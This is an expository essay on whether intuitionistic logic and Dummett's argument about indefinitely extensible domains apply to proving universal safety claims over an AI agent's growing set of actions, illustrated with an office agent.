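# Intuitionistic logic for universal safety claims over open-ended action domains

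## The safety claim and the two logics

Intuitionistic logic is a formal logic without the law of excluded middle, the classical principle that for any statement, either it or its negation holds. It grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who published his objections to excluded middle in 1908. His student Arend Heyting gave it a full formal system in 1930. Its theorems are some, but not all, of the theorems of classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics. The British philosopher Michael Dummett later argued that intuitionistic logic is the right one for reasoning about any domain that can always be extended. His examples came from mathematics, where, for instance, any definite collection of ordinal numbers gives rise to another ordinal outside it.

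An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out tasks on a computer. The actions open to an agent look like another domain of this kind, because developers keep giving agents new tools and agents can write tools of their own. Yet people most want to establish a universal claim about an agent, that nothing it can do will cause a catastrophe. No published work appears to apply Dummett's argument to such claims. The logic and philosophy below come from the literature, but the application to agents is new, and its support comes only from the reasoning given here.

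### An office agent

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that can read files on the company drive and send email. Next month the firm may connect it to the calendar or the payments system. The agent can also write scripts, such as one that reads every file in a folder and mails the contents to a list of addresses, which it could not previously do in one step.

An *action* is a kind of act, such as "send an email", and not a single performance of it. An agent that sends a thousand emails has performed one action a thousand times. The kinds can be as fine as the safety argument needs, so "email the client database to an outside address" may count as an action in its own right. Write C(x) for "action x causes catastrophe", where the firm has settled beforehand what a catastrophe is: say, the permanent loss of all its client records. With ∀ for "for all", ∃ for "there is" and ¬ for "not", the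 safety claim is

∀x¬C(x)

or in words, no action causes catastrophe.

A second predicate, S(x), means that someone has reviewed action x and certified it as safe. This differs from ¬C(x), because an action such as reading files may be harmless for years before anyone certifies it. If the review procedure is sound, S(x) implies ¬C(x), but the converse need not hold, and a missing certificate is no evidence of harm. A firm that blocks every uncertified action is taking a precaution, perhaps a good one, but it learns nothing about C by doing so. The universal claims differ too. Each new script makes "every action is certified" false until a reviewer certifies the script, while "no action causes catastrophe" may remain true throughout.

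### Truth tables and proofs

Classical logic explains its vocabulary by truth values. Each statement is true or false, and a table gives the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. For example, "A or B" is true when at least one of the two is true, and "not A" is true when A is false. "All" and "some" work the same way over the whole domain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic logic and antirealism* (1998) points out that the tables justify excluded middle only because they already assume bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. This assumption seems harmless for the office agent with its two original actions, where the safety claim amounts to "reading files does not cause catastrophe, and neither does sending email".

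Intuitionistic logic explains the same vocabulary by what would count as a proof. The usual account is named after Brouwer, Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The middle column below follows the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008), and the right-hand column applies it to the office agent.

| Statement | What proves it | For the office agent |
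|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B ("and") | a proof of A and a proof of B | one proof about reading files and another about sending email |
| A ∨ B ("or") | a proof of A or a proof of B, offered as evidence for the whole | for "the calendar tool or the payments tool is harmless", a proof about one of the two |
| A → B ("if") | a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B | a method that turns a script's certificate into a proof that the script does not cause catastrophe |
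| ¬A ("not") | a construction that turns any supposed proof of A into a contradiction | an argument that a proof of "sending email causes catastrophe" would lead to absurdity |
| ∀xA(x) ("all") | a construction that turns a proof that d belongs to the domain into a proof of A(d) | a method that takes any action, with evidence that the agent can perform it, and returns a proof that it does not cause catastrophe |
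| ∃xA(x) ("some") | a member d of the domain, with a proof of A(d) | a particular action and a proof that it causes catastrophe |

The clause for "all" matters most here. It requires a method that works for anything that turns out to belong to the domain, including actions nobody has thought of. Checking each action on a list is not enough if the list may grow, but an argument from how the firm has set up the agent might be. Suppose that everything the agent does, with any tool, runs under a user account that cannot alter or delete the backups of the client records. Then evidence that the agent can perform x is also evidence that x runs under that account, so the backups survive x. Since this argument does not depend on a list of actions, intuitionistic logic does not rule out proving universal claims about an open-ended agent.

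The mathematician Hermann Weyl, who took Brouwer's side in the 1920s, understood universal statements in much this way. According to *Weyl, Gödel and the Grundlagenstreit* (Contu, 2023), Weyl regarded "all numbers are so-and-so" as an instruction for producing judgements about particular numbers, not as an infinitely long "and".

Intuitionistic negation is also stronger than the everyday "not". The formula ¬S(x) means that a certificate for x would lead to a contradiction, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody has certified x yet.

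The meaning of the table depends on what counts as a "construction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have understood the word in different ways, and that on a loose enough understanding the six clauses even validate classical logic. The two logics differ once a construction has to be a method that someone could in principle carry out.

### Three classical principles

*Excluded middle* is the schema A ∨ ¬A. *Double negation elimination* is the schema ¬¬A → A, which means that if the denial of A is absurd, then A is true. Accepting either as a general law means accepting the other.

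Intuitionistic logic already proves ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A). If A ∨ ¬A were absurd, A would be absurd too, since A implies A ∨ ¬A. So ¬A would hold. But ¬A also implies A ∨ ¬A, which is a contradiction. Double negation elimination then gives excluded middle. Conversely, excluded middle gives double negation elimination. Given A ∨ ¬A and ¬¬A, A must hold because ¬A contradicts ¬¬A.

The first half of this argument also clears up a common misunderstanding. An intuitionist declines to assert A ∨ ¬A without a proof of A or of ¬A, but does not think that excluded middle fails for some particular statement, or that there is a third truth value between true and false. Nobody can refute an instance of excluded middle, because its double negation is a theorem.

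According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, Brouwer held that the principle looks obvious because logicians abstracted it from finite situations and then extended it to infinite collections without justification. A case-by-case check of a finite collection comes to an end, and if each case has an answer, so does the question about all of them. The firm can do this for reading files and sending email, provided it can settle each of the two. When there is no last case, the check can settle the question about all of them only by finding a counterexample.

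Being able to decide every individual case may not justify asserting that a counterexample either exists or does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* describes what Brouwer called "fleeing" properties. There is a method for deciding whether any given number has such a property, but nobody knows of a number that has it or can show that there is none. Its example is being a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Arithmetic can decide any given number, but until the conjecture is proved or refuted, no one can assert "there is a counterexample or there is none" on the intuitionistic reading. A firm with a flawless test for catastrophic actions could be in the same position if every action tested so far has passed, more actions keep arriving, and there is no general argument about the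 ones to come.

*Quantifier duality* is the classical equivalence of "not everything is non-F" and "something is F", in symbols ¬∀x¬F(x) ↔ ∃xF(x). Intuitionistic logic keeps only the direction from "something is F" to "not everything is non-F". If the firm has found a catastrophic action a, then "no action causes catastrophe" would imply that a does not cause catastrophe, which is a contradiction. So ∃xC(x) implies ¬∀x¬C(x), where C(x) means that action x causes catastrophe.

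The reverse inference, from ¬∀x¬C(x) to ∃xC(x), fails in intuitionistic logic. Potter, in *Classical arithmetic is part of intuitionistic arithmetic*, treats it as the central case of disagreement between the two logics. Deriving a contradiction from ∀x¬C(x) establishes ¬∀x¬C(x), which is equivalent to ¬¬∃xC(x) in both logics. A classical reasoner removes the double negation and concludes that there is a catastrophic action. An intuitionist does not draw this conclusion, because asserting ∃xC(x) requires a way of finding such an action, and the contradiction does not provide one.

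In a 1922 passage that Contu quotes, David Hilbert, a defender of classical mathematics, conceded that in an infinite domain, if A(x) does not hold for all x, we do not yet know that an object lacking the property is actually at hand. Twelve years later, Hilbert and Paul Bernays wrote that "there is a number with this property" and its strict denial correspond to two separate ways of coming to know something. We can find such a number, or we can grasp a general law that excludes it, but logic alone does not guarantee that we will do either. In the firm's case, testers may not have found a catastrophic action, and the firm may also lack a general law that excludes one, which would be something like the argument from backups.

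Intuitionistic logic allows the inference from ¬∀x¬F(x) to ∃xF(x) when ∃xF(x) is decidable, meaning that ∃xF(x) ∨ ¬∃xF(x) holds. Metamath's *dfexdc* (2018), an entry in a public library of computer-checked proofs, derives the full equivalence of the two statements from this assumption. ¬∀x¬F(x) implies ¬¬∃xF(x), which rules out ¬∃xF(x) and leaves ∃xF(x). A test for each separate action does not satisfy the assumption, because ∃xF(x) must be decidable as a whole.

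By Metamath's *Theorem exnalim* (2018), ∃x¬S(x) implies ¬∀xS(x), so an action that cannot be certified refutes the claim that every action is certified. The converse holds in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. A proof that not every action can be certified therefore does not necessarily identify one that cannot.

The safety claim can be written as ∀x¬C(x), "every action is free of catastrophe", or as ¬∃xC(x), "there is no catastrophic action". The two forms are equivalent in both classical and intuitionistic logic, and Metamath's *alnex* (1993) has the computer-checked proof. To get from the first to the second, suppose every action is free of catastrophe. A catastrophic action a would then give both C(a) and ¬C(a), so there is none. To get from the second to the first, suppose there is no catastrophic action. For any action a, C(a) would contradict this, so ¬C(a). Neither direction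 requires a list of the actions. A safety argument can therefore use either form in either logic. A difficulty arises when someone denies the claim and wants to draw a conclusion about a particular action.

### Two routes to intuitionistic logic

Kurt Gödel showed in 1933 that if intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent, then classical arithmetic is too. Potter concludes that intuitionism gives no extra protection against contradiction. Anyone reasoning about an office agent therefore needs some other reason to give up classical principles, and philosophers have offered two quite different kinds.

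The more familiar kind starts from truth. On this view, proofs make mathematical statements true. Since nothing guarantees that every statement has a proof or a refutation, nothing guarantees that every statement is true or false. Brouwer and Dummett reached this view in different ways, which van Atten (2026) compares at length in *On distance and proximity between Dummett and Brouwer*. Brouwer held that mathematical objects are mental constructions and that truths about them come into being with the act of constructing. Dummett thought that approach untenable and argued from language instead. He held that speakers must be able to show that they understand a sentence, and that they could not show a grasp of truth conditions they could never recognise as met.

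This view may suit numbers, but it applies poorly to the firm's agent. Whether a script deletes the client records depends on the script, the drive and the permissions. Few engineers would accept that there is no answer until someone proves one.

The other kind of reason, which is the one that matters for AI agents, starts from the domain. It allows that each statement C(a) about an action the agent now has may be determinately true or false, so that the action either causes catastrophe or does not, even if nobody knows which. The difficulty arises only with "all" and "some", because those words have to cover actions that do not exist yet. Weyl is a forerunner here as well. Contu reads him as locating the problem in quantification over infinite domains and not in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", though Contu marks this reading as an extrapolation. Dummett made the argument explicit for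 domains that are always open to extension. Richard Kimberly Heck, whom van Atten quotes, calls it "a very different sort of argument for intuitionism" from Dummett's argument about meaning. Heck also describes it as specific to mathematics, so anyone applying it to agents has to show that actions resemble sets and ordinals in the relevant respect.

Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, observe that Dummett claimed a direct link between unfinished domains and intuitionistic logic, but that nobody had substantiated it. They find that one reasonable way of understanding an unfinished domain preserves classical logic, while a stricter one leads to intuitionistic logic without relying on the idea that truth is provability. The growth of an agent's abilities therefore does not by itself settle which logic applies. Their result also shows that people can use the table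 of proofs without equating truth with proof. An engineer can be a thoroughgoing realist about what scripts do to hard drives and still use the table to say what a safety argument has to provide.

Dummett's reasoning therefore needs checking premise by premise before a safety argument can rely on it. The practical question is which steps are still allowed in such an argument if the list of actions is never complete.

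## Dummett's argument about domains that cannot be completed

Dummett's argument goes back to the paradoxes that mathematicians found in set theory around 1900. The best known is Bertrand Russell's, which concerns the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. In 1906 Russell traced such contradictions to what he called "self-reproductive" classes. He observed that, for some properties, we can use any class of things that have the property to define a new thing that also has it, so we can never gather everything with the property into one whole. *Poincaré, Richard's Paradox and Indefinite Extensibility* follows this idea through early twentieth-century debates, in which writers applied it to definability as well as to classes.

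Brouwer described something very similar in his 1907 dissertation, which he called a "denumerably unfinished" set. We can never construct more than a countable part of such a set (one whose members we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on), but a fixed procedure gives further members from any such part. Van Atten finds no sign that Brouwer knew Russell's 1906 paper, but Brouwer's notebooks show that he wrote his first remark on the subject while reading an earlier book by Russell, *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903).

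Dummett introduced the term "indefinitely extensible" in a 1963 paper on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted, and Dummett thought that we can still recognise this "Gödel sentence" as true. This posed a problem for his view that the meaning of a sentence lies in how people use it. If no system captures everything we understand about numbers, our understanding seems to go beyond any description of our practice. According to *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"* (Wright, 1994), Dummett's solution was that the concept of a ground for asserting something of all numbers is indefinitely extensible, and that this is a kind of vagueness. If so, our earlier understanding of arithmetic need not have fully determined that we must accept the Gödel sentence.

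Dummett did not yet use the idea against classical logic in his 1963 paper. According to Wright (2018), in *How high the sky?*, he first stated the argument against classical logic explicitly in *Frege: Philosophy of Mathematics* (1991), though earlier works contain hints of it. One hint is in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), which Harding (2025) quotes in *Paradoxes of Infinity and Beyond*. Dummett wrote there that the main lesson of the paradoxes is that quantifying over certain domains does not always yield "a sentence with a determinate truth-value". Wright (2019), in *How did the serpent of inconsistency enter Frege's paradise?*, suspects that between the two books Dummett went from regarding quantification over absolutely all objects as illegitimate to allowing it, provided it is not understood classically.

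### An ordinal outside every collection of ordinals

Dummett's 1993 essay "What is Mathematics About?" defines an *indefinitely extensible* concept roughly as one for which, whenever we have a definite conception of some totality of its instances, we can use that totality to describe a larger totality of its instances.

His standard example is the concept of an ordinal number. Ordinals measure the length of well-ordered series, in which every non-empty part has a first member. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is the length of the series of all finite ordinals, and adding a member at the end of that series gives a series of length ω+1.

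Wright sets out the step from a collection of ordinals to a new ordinal:

1. Take any definite collection O of ordinals, for example 0 and 3.
2. Fill in the gaps to get O′, which contains every ordinal less than or equal to some member of O. Here O′ is 0, 1, 2, 3.
3. O′ is well-ordered, so it has a length γ. Here γ is 4.
4. Add one element to the end of O′. The new series has length γ+1, here 5, and this ordinal is not in O.

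In the example, 4 would have been enough, but people who start counting at 1 need the extra element, because their series 1, 2, 3 has length 3, which is already in the series. The steps also work for infinite collections. If O contains all the finite ordinals, they give ω+1.

Now let O be the collection of all ordinals. The same steps give an ordinal that is not in O, which is a contradiction. This is the Burali-Forti paradox. Dummett responds that the ordinals do not form a definite totality, so they cannot serve as the starting collection.

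### From extensibility to intuitionistic logic

The argument against classical logic has six steps:

1. The concept in question is indefinitely extensible.
2. Its instances therefore form no definite totality.
3. So we cannot rely on the instances to fix the truth value of a statement about all of them.
4. So nothing guarantees that every such statement is true or false.
5. So we are not justified in asserting excluded middle for every such statement.
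6. The logic that remains for these statements is intuitionistic logic.

None of the listed steps depends on equating truth with proof, but philosophers have objected to all of them, and some are much weaker than others.

### The word "definite"

Dummett's definition of an indefinitely extensible concept uses the word "definite", which seems to mean only "not indefinitely extensible", so readers who do not already understand the term learn little from it. The American logician George Boolos dismissed the notion entirely. Dummett had blamed the contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system of logic on Frege's having no "glimmering of a suspicion" that such concepts exist, and Boolos replied that the lack of suspicion was to Frege's credit.

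Wright shows that deleting the word "definite" from Dummett's definition does not help. If we may start from any totality of sets, we can start with all the sets, and there is no larger totality of sets. If we may start only from totalities that leave something out, every concept trivially counts as indefinitely extensible.

In 2006 Stewart Shapiro and Crispin Wright proposed a way round the circle. They replace "definite" with some specified property of collections, such as being finite. Let P be a concept, and let Π be a property that concepts like P may have. They call P *indefinitely extensible with respect to Π* exactly when some function F, which assigns objects to concepts, meets three conditions for every sub-concept Q of P that has Π:

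1. F(Q) falls under P;
2. F(Q) does not fall under Q;
3. Q′ also has Π, where Q′ is the concept that applies to F(Q), to everything Q applies to, and to nothing else.

The third condition allows us to apply F again. The table gives four of Wright's examples.

| Concept P | Property Π of a collection | New instance F(Q) | Where the growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural number | it is finite | the successor of its largest member | at ω |
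| real number | it is countable | a number that Cantor's diagonal method constructs to differ from every member | at the first uncountable ordinal, at the latest |
| truth of arithmetic | a program could list its members | a Gödel sentence for the collection | before the first uncountable ordinal |
| ordinal number | it has the length of some well-ordered series | the successor of that length | nowhere |

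The last column matters because in some cases the growth stops. If we start with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, F gives 3, then 4, and so on. The collection is still finite after any finite number of steps, but after ω steps it contains every natural number. It is then infinite, so the definition does not guarantee a further number.

The truths of arithmetic can be extended further. We can start with the theorems of a standard system, add its Gödel sentence, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. After all the finite steps, we can combine the results and continue from there. But each new Gödel sentence requires a system whose axioms a program could list. There are uncountably many countable ordinals and only countably many programs, so the series must stop at some countable ordinal.

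When some ordinal λ limits the length of the series in this way, P is only *up-to-λ-extensible* with respect to Π. If there is no such λ, P is *properly* indefinitely extensible with respect to Π. P is indefinitely extensible without qualification if it is properly indefinitely extensible with respect to at least one Π.

This removes the circle, but the result still depends on which ordinals one accepts. Someone who believes only in finite ordinals will not accept ω as a limit, and so will count "natural number" as indefinitely extensible without qualification. Wright suggests that this explains why Dummett applied the term even to the natural numbers, when most mathematicians would confine it to cases like the ordinals. Which ordinals one accepts will also affect whether the actions of an AI agent count as indefinitely extensible.

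Costantini, in *Absolute Generality*, rejects the repair and builds a different definition from a logic of possibility and plurals. Uzquiano, in *Varieties of Indefinite Extensibility*, prefers a linguistic model of the phenomenon. Crosilla and Linnebo argue that some philosophically interesting notions of definiteness can be made precise, in answer to the suspicion that philosophers' talk of definiteness is mathematically sterile. Boolos's complaint therefore no longer seems a good reason to stop at the first step, although the choice of definition remains open.

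Another problem with the Gödel example, noted by critics such as Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's reasoning proves only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Dummett knew this. According to Wright, he answered that if we already accept the axioms as true and the rules of inference as preserving truth, we can show by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem is true, and hence that the system is consistent. His answer is correct, but it gives no new reason to trust the system, so our confidence in each extension depends on our confidence in the system before it.

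### Talking about everything

The second step, that the instances form no definite totality, seems to conflict with our ability to talk about everything. Timothy Williamson defended that ability in 2003, and Costantini summarises the case. Metaphysicians make claims about everything there is, and logicians intend their laws to hold without exception. Even "Pegasus does not exist" seems to mean that nothing whatever is Pegasus, because a claim about a limited domain would leave room for Pegasus outside it. Similarly, if "no action causes catastrophe" covered only the actions on this month's list, it could be true even if a script caused catastrophe next month.

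People who deny that we can generalise over everything also have trouble stating their view, because "No statement is about absolutely everything" itself looks like a statement about absolutely everything.

These points count against the position Dummett apparently held first, but they count little against his later one. The later Dummett agrees that we can make statements about all sets or all ordinals, and disputes only whether each such statement must be true or false. Williamson's examples show that we make unrestricted statements, not that classical logic applies to them. Costantini also accepts both indefinite extensibility and absolute generality. On his view, an ordinary quantifier always ranges over less than everything, but he uses modal operators to express another kind of generality, which covers everything without needing a domain that contains everything.

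Richard Cartwright's more direct objection, as Harding reports it, is that some objects can exist without there being a set of them. On this view, Russell's paradox shows only that no class contains exactly the classes that are not members of themselves. We can still quantify over all classes with classical logic. Opponents usually reply that Cartwright never explains when objects form a set and when they are a mere aggregate.

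That is a reasonable complaint about Cartwright's account of sets, but it gives Dummett little support, because someone could leave the question about sets unanswered and still think there is a plain fact about which objects there are. Clark (1998), in *Dummett's Argument for the Indefinite Extensibility of Set and Real Number*, takes roughly this position, agreeing that the sets form an indefinitely extensible domain but doubting that this raises any question about which sets there are. If Clark is right, Dummett's argument fails in moving from the second step to the third.

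### Red figures and round figures

The third step therefore needs a reason why extensibility should affect truth values. In classical semantics, each F either satisfies a statement about all Fs or does not, and these results together determine the statement's truth value. Wright reads Dummett as denying that this works when it is indeterminate how far the Fs extend, and illustrates the point with a row of coloured figures.

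A row of figures changes from bright red and circular at one end to pale orange and elliptical at the other, so gradually that nobody can tell neighbouring figures apart by eye. Some figures may be borderline cases of both "red" and "round". It is then indeterminate whether such a figure is red and not round, and so whether it is a counterexample to the generalisation that all the red figures are round. If there are no clearer counterexamples, nothing about the individual figures makes the generalisation true or false.

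Suppose we now learn that whoever built the row had instructions to change the colour faster than the shape, so that the first figures of doubtful colour are still definitely round. This can settle the question, even though "red" and "round" are as vague as before. Wright concludes that when the extent of a concept is indeterminate, a generalisation about its instances can be true only because of the concept itself or the "rules of construction" for the series. The argument from backups for the office agent similarly relies on the rule that every action runs under an account that cannot delete the client records.

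Wright points out a limit to the comparison. Unlike the red figures, which fade into orange ones, the ordinals have no borderline cases, so the extent of the ordinals must be indeterminate for another reason. Wright's reason is that our explanation of how far they go is circular. They go on for as long as we can repeat two operations, taking the next ordinal and taking the limit of a series of ordinals. The only answer to how many repetitions are possible is that for every ordinal there is a possible series of repetitions of that length. Since we need to know the extent of the ordinals to understand this explanation, we have no clear concept of that extent.

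A committed Platonist can accept all this and reply that the ordinals have a determinate extent of which we lack a clear concept. Wright agrees that the argument has no force against such a Platonist. It works only if we also assume, as Dummett did, that a mathematical domain is no more determinate than our conception of it. This assumption seems to be the weakest point in the argument, and Clark's doubt amounts to rejecting it. The assumption is also much more plausible for ordinals than for scripts on a company's server. Van Atten mentions another challenge, a January 2026 manuscript in which Wesley Wrigley argues that Dummett's case against Platonism and classical logic fails on both an intensional and an extensional reading of "indefinitely extensible".

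### Whether axioms could guarantee a truth value

If the instances do not fix the truth value of every generalisation, something else might. Many philosophers of mathematics have looked to *categorical* axioms, meaning that any two structures satisfying them have the same form. If the axioms describe only one structure, it seems that every statement about it should be true or false.

Wright is sceptical, because categoricity does not guarantee that some determinate structure is right. It means only that at least one of any two candidate structures with different forms must be wrong. If the natural numbers were somehow indeterminate in extent, the categorical axioms for arithmetic would show only that all acceptable interpretations are indeterminate in matching ways. Categoricity seems to establish more because model theory conventionally takes the domain of a structure to be a set, which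 assumes the definiteness in question.

The usual axioms of set theory are not categorical, even in their strongest form. They fix the sets up to a certain enormous size and leave open how much further the sets go. William Tait argued from this that some statements about sets have no determinate truth value. The philosopher Ian Rumfitt, in *The Boundary Stones of Thought*, prefers Tait's argument to Dummett's because it relies on the actual axioms and avoids the "rather dark" notion of indefinite extensibility. Wright thinks Dummett's argument is deeper. Tait has to assume that the axioms exhaust our concept of set. But most of us think we have a determinate conception of the natural numbers, and few of us got it from the categorical axioms. A set theorist could likewise claim a conception of sets that goes beyond the axioms, and the natural way to challenge that claim is to argue that the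 concept of set is indefinitely extensible.

### Rumfitt's defence of excluded middle

Rumfitt agrees that nothing guarantees that every statement about sets has a truth value, but he keeps classical logic. If this position is stable, Dummett's fifth step fails, because excluded middle can hold without bivalence.

Rumfitt reinterprets the language of set theory using a translation that Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen devised, in which "A or B" becomes "A and B are not both false", or ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). Excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, becomes ¬(¬A ∧ ¬¬A). This means only that ¬A and its negation are not both true, which intuitionists also accept.

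Wright replies that the translated "or" is no longer a real "or". When we assert "A or B" in the ordinary sense, we commit ourselves to one of the two being determinately true. The translated version rules out only that both negations are true, and that could hold while A and B are both indeterminate. Wright also argues that ordinary "or" is part of how we understand set theory, since the union of two sets contains whatever is in one or the other, so a theory without it might not be about sets at all.

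A different defence of classical logic without bivalence seems open to the same reply. Tor Sandqvist's semantics explains the meaning of sentences by their role in inference, without assuming that each is true or false. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (Gheorghiu, 2026) applies it to Dummett's problem about Gödel's theorem. The semantics validates classical logic, but it defines "A or B" as an abbreviation for ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B) and "there is an F" as an abbreviation for "not everything is non-F". A firm that reasoned this way about its agent would learn nothing new by inferring "some action causes catastrophe" from "not every action is harmless".

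Wright's second reply concerns a short argument from excluded middle to bivalence. Suppose that A or not-A. If A, then the sentence "A" is true. If not-A, then the sentence "not-A" is true. So one of the two sentences is true, which is bivalence. Someone who keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence must find a mistake in this argument. Rumfitt rejects the step from A to "'A' is true" when A is indeterminate, arguing that the conditional then has an indeterminate first part and a false second part.

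Wright objects that this treats being indeterminate as a way of being untrue. He thinks that, at least with ordinary vagueness, the truth of an unsettled statement is still compatible with everything that has been settled. This reply is less secure than the first for sets, because Wright allows that statements about the size of infinite sets may be indeterminate in a different way. He mainly objects that Rumfitt treats all the cases alike. He also asks why Rumfitt needs to block the argument, since if "or" has the weak translated sense throughout, the conclusion does not express bivalence and Rumfitt could accept it.

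### Stronger logics than the intuitionistic one

Giving up excluded middle as a general law does not by itself lead to intuitionistic logic. Many intermediate logics add some, but not all, classical principles to intuitionistic logic. Dummett needs a reason to choose intuitionistic logic over these stronger logics.

According to *Dummett's case for Constructivist Logicism*, Dummett's 1991 book ends by proposing that only a constructivist understanding of generality offers a way out of the problems that defeated Frege. This proposal fits Wright's reconstruction well. If a generalisation about an extensible domain can be true only because of the rules by which the domain grows, it is natural to explain "all" by a method that covers whatever the rules produce. The intuitionistic clause for "all" requires something close to this.

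The fact that a domain is never complete does not by itself force anyone to adopt intuitionistic logic. *The Logic of Potential Infinity* gives two precise accounts of what it is for a concept to be potentially infinite and describes a model in which the natural numbers satisfy both. The logic of this model is much stronger than intuitionistic logic. Costantini devotes an appendix to indefinite extensibility without intuitionism, and Linnebo and Shapiro found that one reasonable account of unfinished domains leaves classical logic intact.

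The sixth step therefore fails as a general claim. Intuitionistic logic still has a practical advantage for someone who does not know which of these accounts is correct. Every intuitionistically valid inference is also valid in the stronger logics, including classical logic, so a proof that uses only intuitionistic steps remains valid if one of those logics turns out to be right.

### Brouwer's growing collections

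Brouwer reached intuitionistic logic from similar ideas, and van Atten's comparison shows that Dummett's version lacks an independent explanation of what "definite" means. For Brouwer, the opposite of "unfinished" is "finished", and a set is finished if we have a law that generates it. We can learn what counts as a law from examples, but Shapiro and Wright think Dummett's notion of definiteness is too sophisticated to learn that way.

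Dummett and van Atten's Brouwer also disagree about the natural numbers. Dummett argued that we clearly grasp only the step from each number to the next, and he doubted that we grasp the totality. Van Atten's Brouwer would answer that we can also construct a further object by reflecting on our own counting. This object is the growing sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is a single object even though it is never complete.

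In his later work, Brouwer replaced unfinished sets with what he called *species*. A species contains the objects we have already constructed that have a certain property. When we construct more objects, we define the species again with the same property, and Brouwer regarded the result as the same species, now larger. Dummett came close to this view in 1991, when he wrote that the concept of ordinal number is better described as having "an increasing sequence of extensions" than as having a hazy extension.

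Van Atten explains what "some" and "all" mean for a growing species S. Let Sᵢ be S at stage i. "Some member of S is F" means that at some stage i, some member of Sᵢ is F. "Every member of S is F" means that at every stage i, every member of Sᵢ is F. Understanding these statements does not require a method for listing the members of S in advance, because most of the stages lie in the future and what we construct there may depend on choices nobody has made yet.

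## Whether the actions open to an AI agent form such a domain

The set of actions open to an AI agent grows much as Brouwer's species do, for instance when the firm connects its office agent to the payments system. But growth alone is a much weaker condition than indefinite extensibility. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines a person's set of possibilities as open-ended if at the next time step it will include a possibility that it doesn't include now. By that standard, an agent that gains a calendar tool next month and then never changes again has open-ended possibilities today.

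Shapiro and Wright's definition also requires a property Π of lists and a function that takes any list with Π and adds an action not already on it, so that the longer list still has Π. Whether such a property and function exist depends on what we count as an action. It could be a string of symbols, a sequence of known actions, a tool or skill, or an act described by its effects in the world.

### Unknown, large and extensible domains

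A firm may be unable to list its agent's actions for reasons unrelated to extensibility. The vendor may have built in forty tools but documented only thirty. The domain is then merely unknown, and the firm could ask the vendor what it contains. Or the list may be too large to write down. If the agent can output any text of up to 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100, there are slightly more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, a finite number but too many for anyone to review.

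A finite domain cannot be indefinitely extensible with respect to Π if at least one list has Π. Starting from that list, each application of the function adds a new action, and the longer list still has Π. After finitely many applications, the list would contain every action in the domain and still have Π, so the function would have to produce another action when none is left.

A concept can also be indefinitely extensible when there is a perfect test for membership. *Kinds of Concepts* (Weaver 2011) gives the example of a finitist, who accepts every individual natural number but no completed infinite collection of them. For the finitist, "prime number" is indefinitely extensible, because anyone can get a new prime from a finite list of primes by multiplying them, adding one and factorising the result. From 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31. Yet a mechanical test decides whether any given number is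 prime. Weaver therefore separates concepts with clear membership from *surveyable* ones, whose instances someone could in principle examine one at a time until none remained. The firm could have a flawless test for whether its agent can perform a given action and still be unable to survey all the actions.

### Strings and sequences

A language model acts by producing text, which other software interprets as an email, a file request or a script. The narrowest way to count its actions is therefore to count strings over a fixed alphabet. These strings form a large finite domain if their length is limited, but otherwise they are extensible with respect to "finite", since adding a symbol to the longest string on any finite list gives a string not on the list. This growth stops at ω, as it does for the natural numbers, so anyone who accepts the set of natural numbers can also accept the set of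 all finite strings as a definite totality.

Counting sequences of known actions matters more for safety than for logic. Reading a client file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Osogami (2025) bases a regulatory proposal on this in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. He argues that developers can recognise and exclude harmful individual actions, but that nobody can be confident about sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. In its simplest form, his proposal would let an agent take T steps on its own once people know that sequences of up to T−1 steps have very low risk.

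Osogami describes the space of individual actions as "well-defined at development". If so, the sequences of those actions are well defined too. An agent with ten basic actions and a limit of six steps has 1,111,110 possible sequences. Without the limit there are infinitely many, but we can write each one as a finite string, so they still belong to a definite totality. Harmless actions can combine into harmful sequences, which is a good reason to review sequences but not a reason to think that the domain lacks a boundary.

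### Tools, skills and the diagonal policy

Agents can also gain tools and skills, some of which they make themselves. According to Osogami, agents could write and run code and use external tools by 2025. He also describes how an agent can gain a skill by working out a plan through slow reasoning and then being trained on the result, which lets it carry out similar tasks without planning again. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find new uses for objects, cites work from 2023 to 2025 in which language models designed tools and systems.

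We can represent a skill as a *policy*, a rule that gives a response to every situation. If we number the situations 1, 2, 3, ... and the responses 0, 1, 2, ..., a policy is a function from numbers to numbers. It is computable if a program can calculate its values, and total if the program always finishes with an answer.

Now suppose that a single program generates a list of total computable policies f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, in the sense that it can work out fₙ(m) for any n and m. Define a new policy by

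g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

In situation n, g's response is the nth policy's response plus one. The table shows this for a list that begins with f₁(n) = 0, f₂(n) = n and f₃(n) = n².

| Policy | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | **2** | 3 |
| f₃ | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| g | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The policy g is computable, because the listing program supplies each fₙ(n), and it is total, because every fₙ is. But g is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ in situation n.

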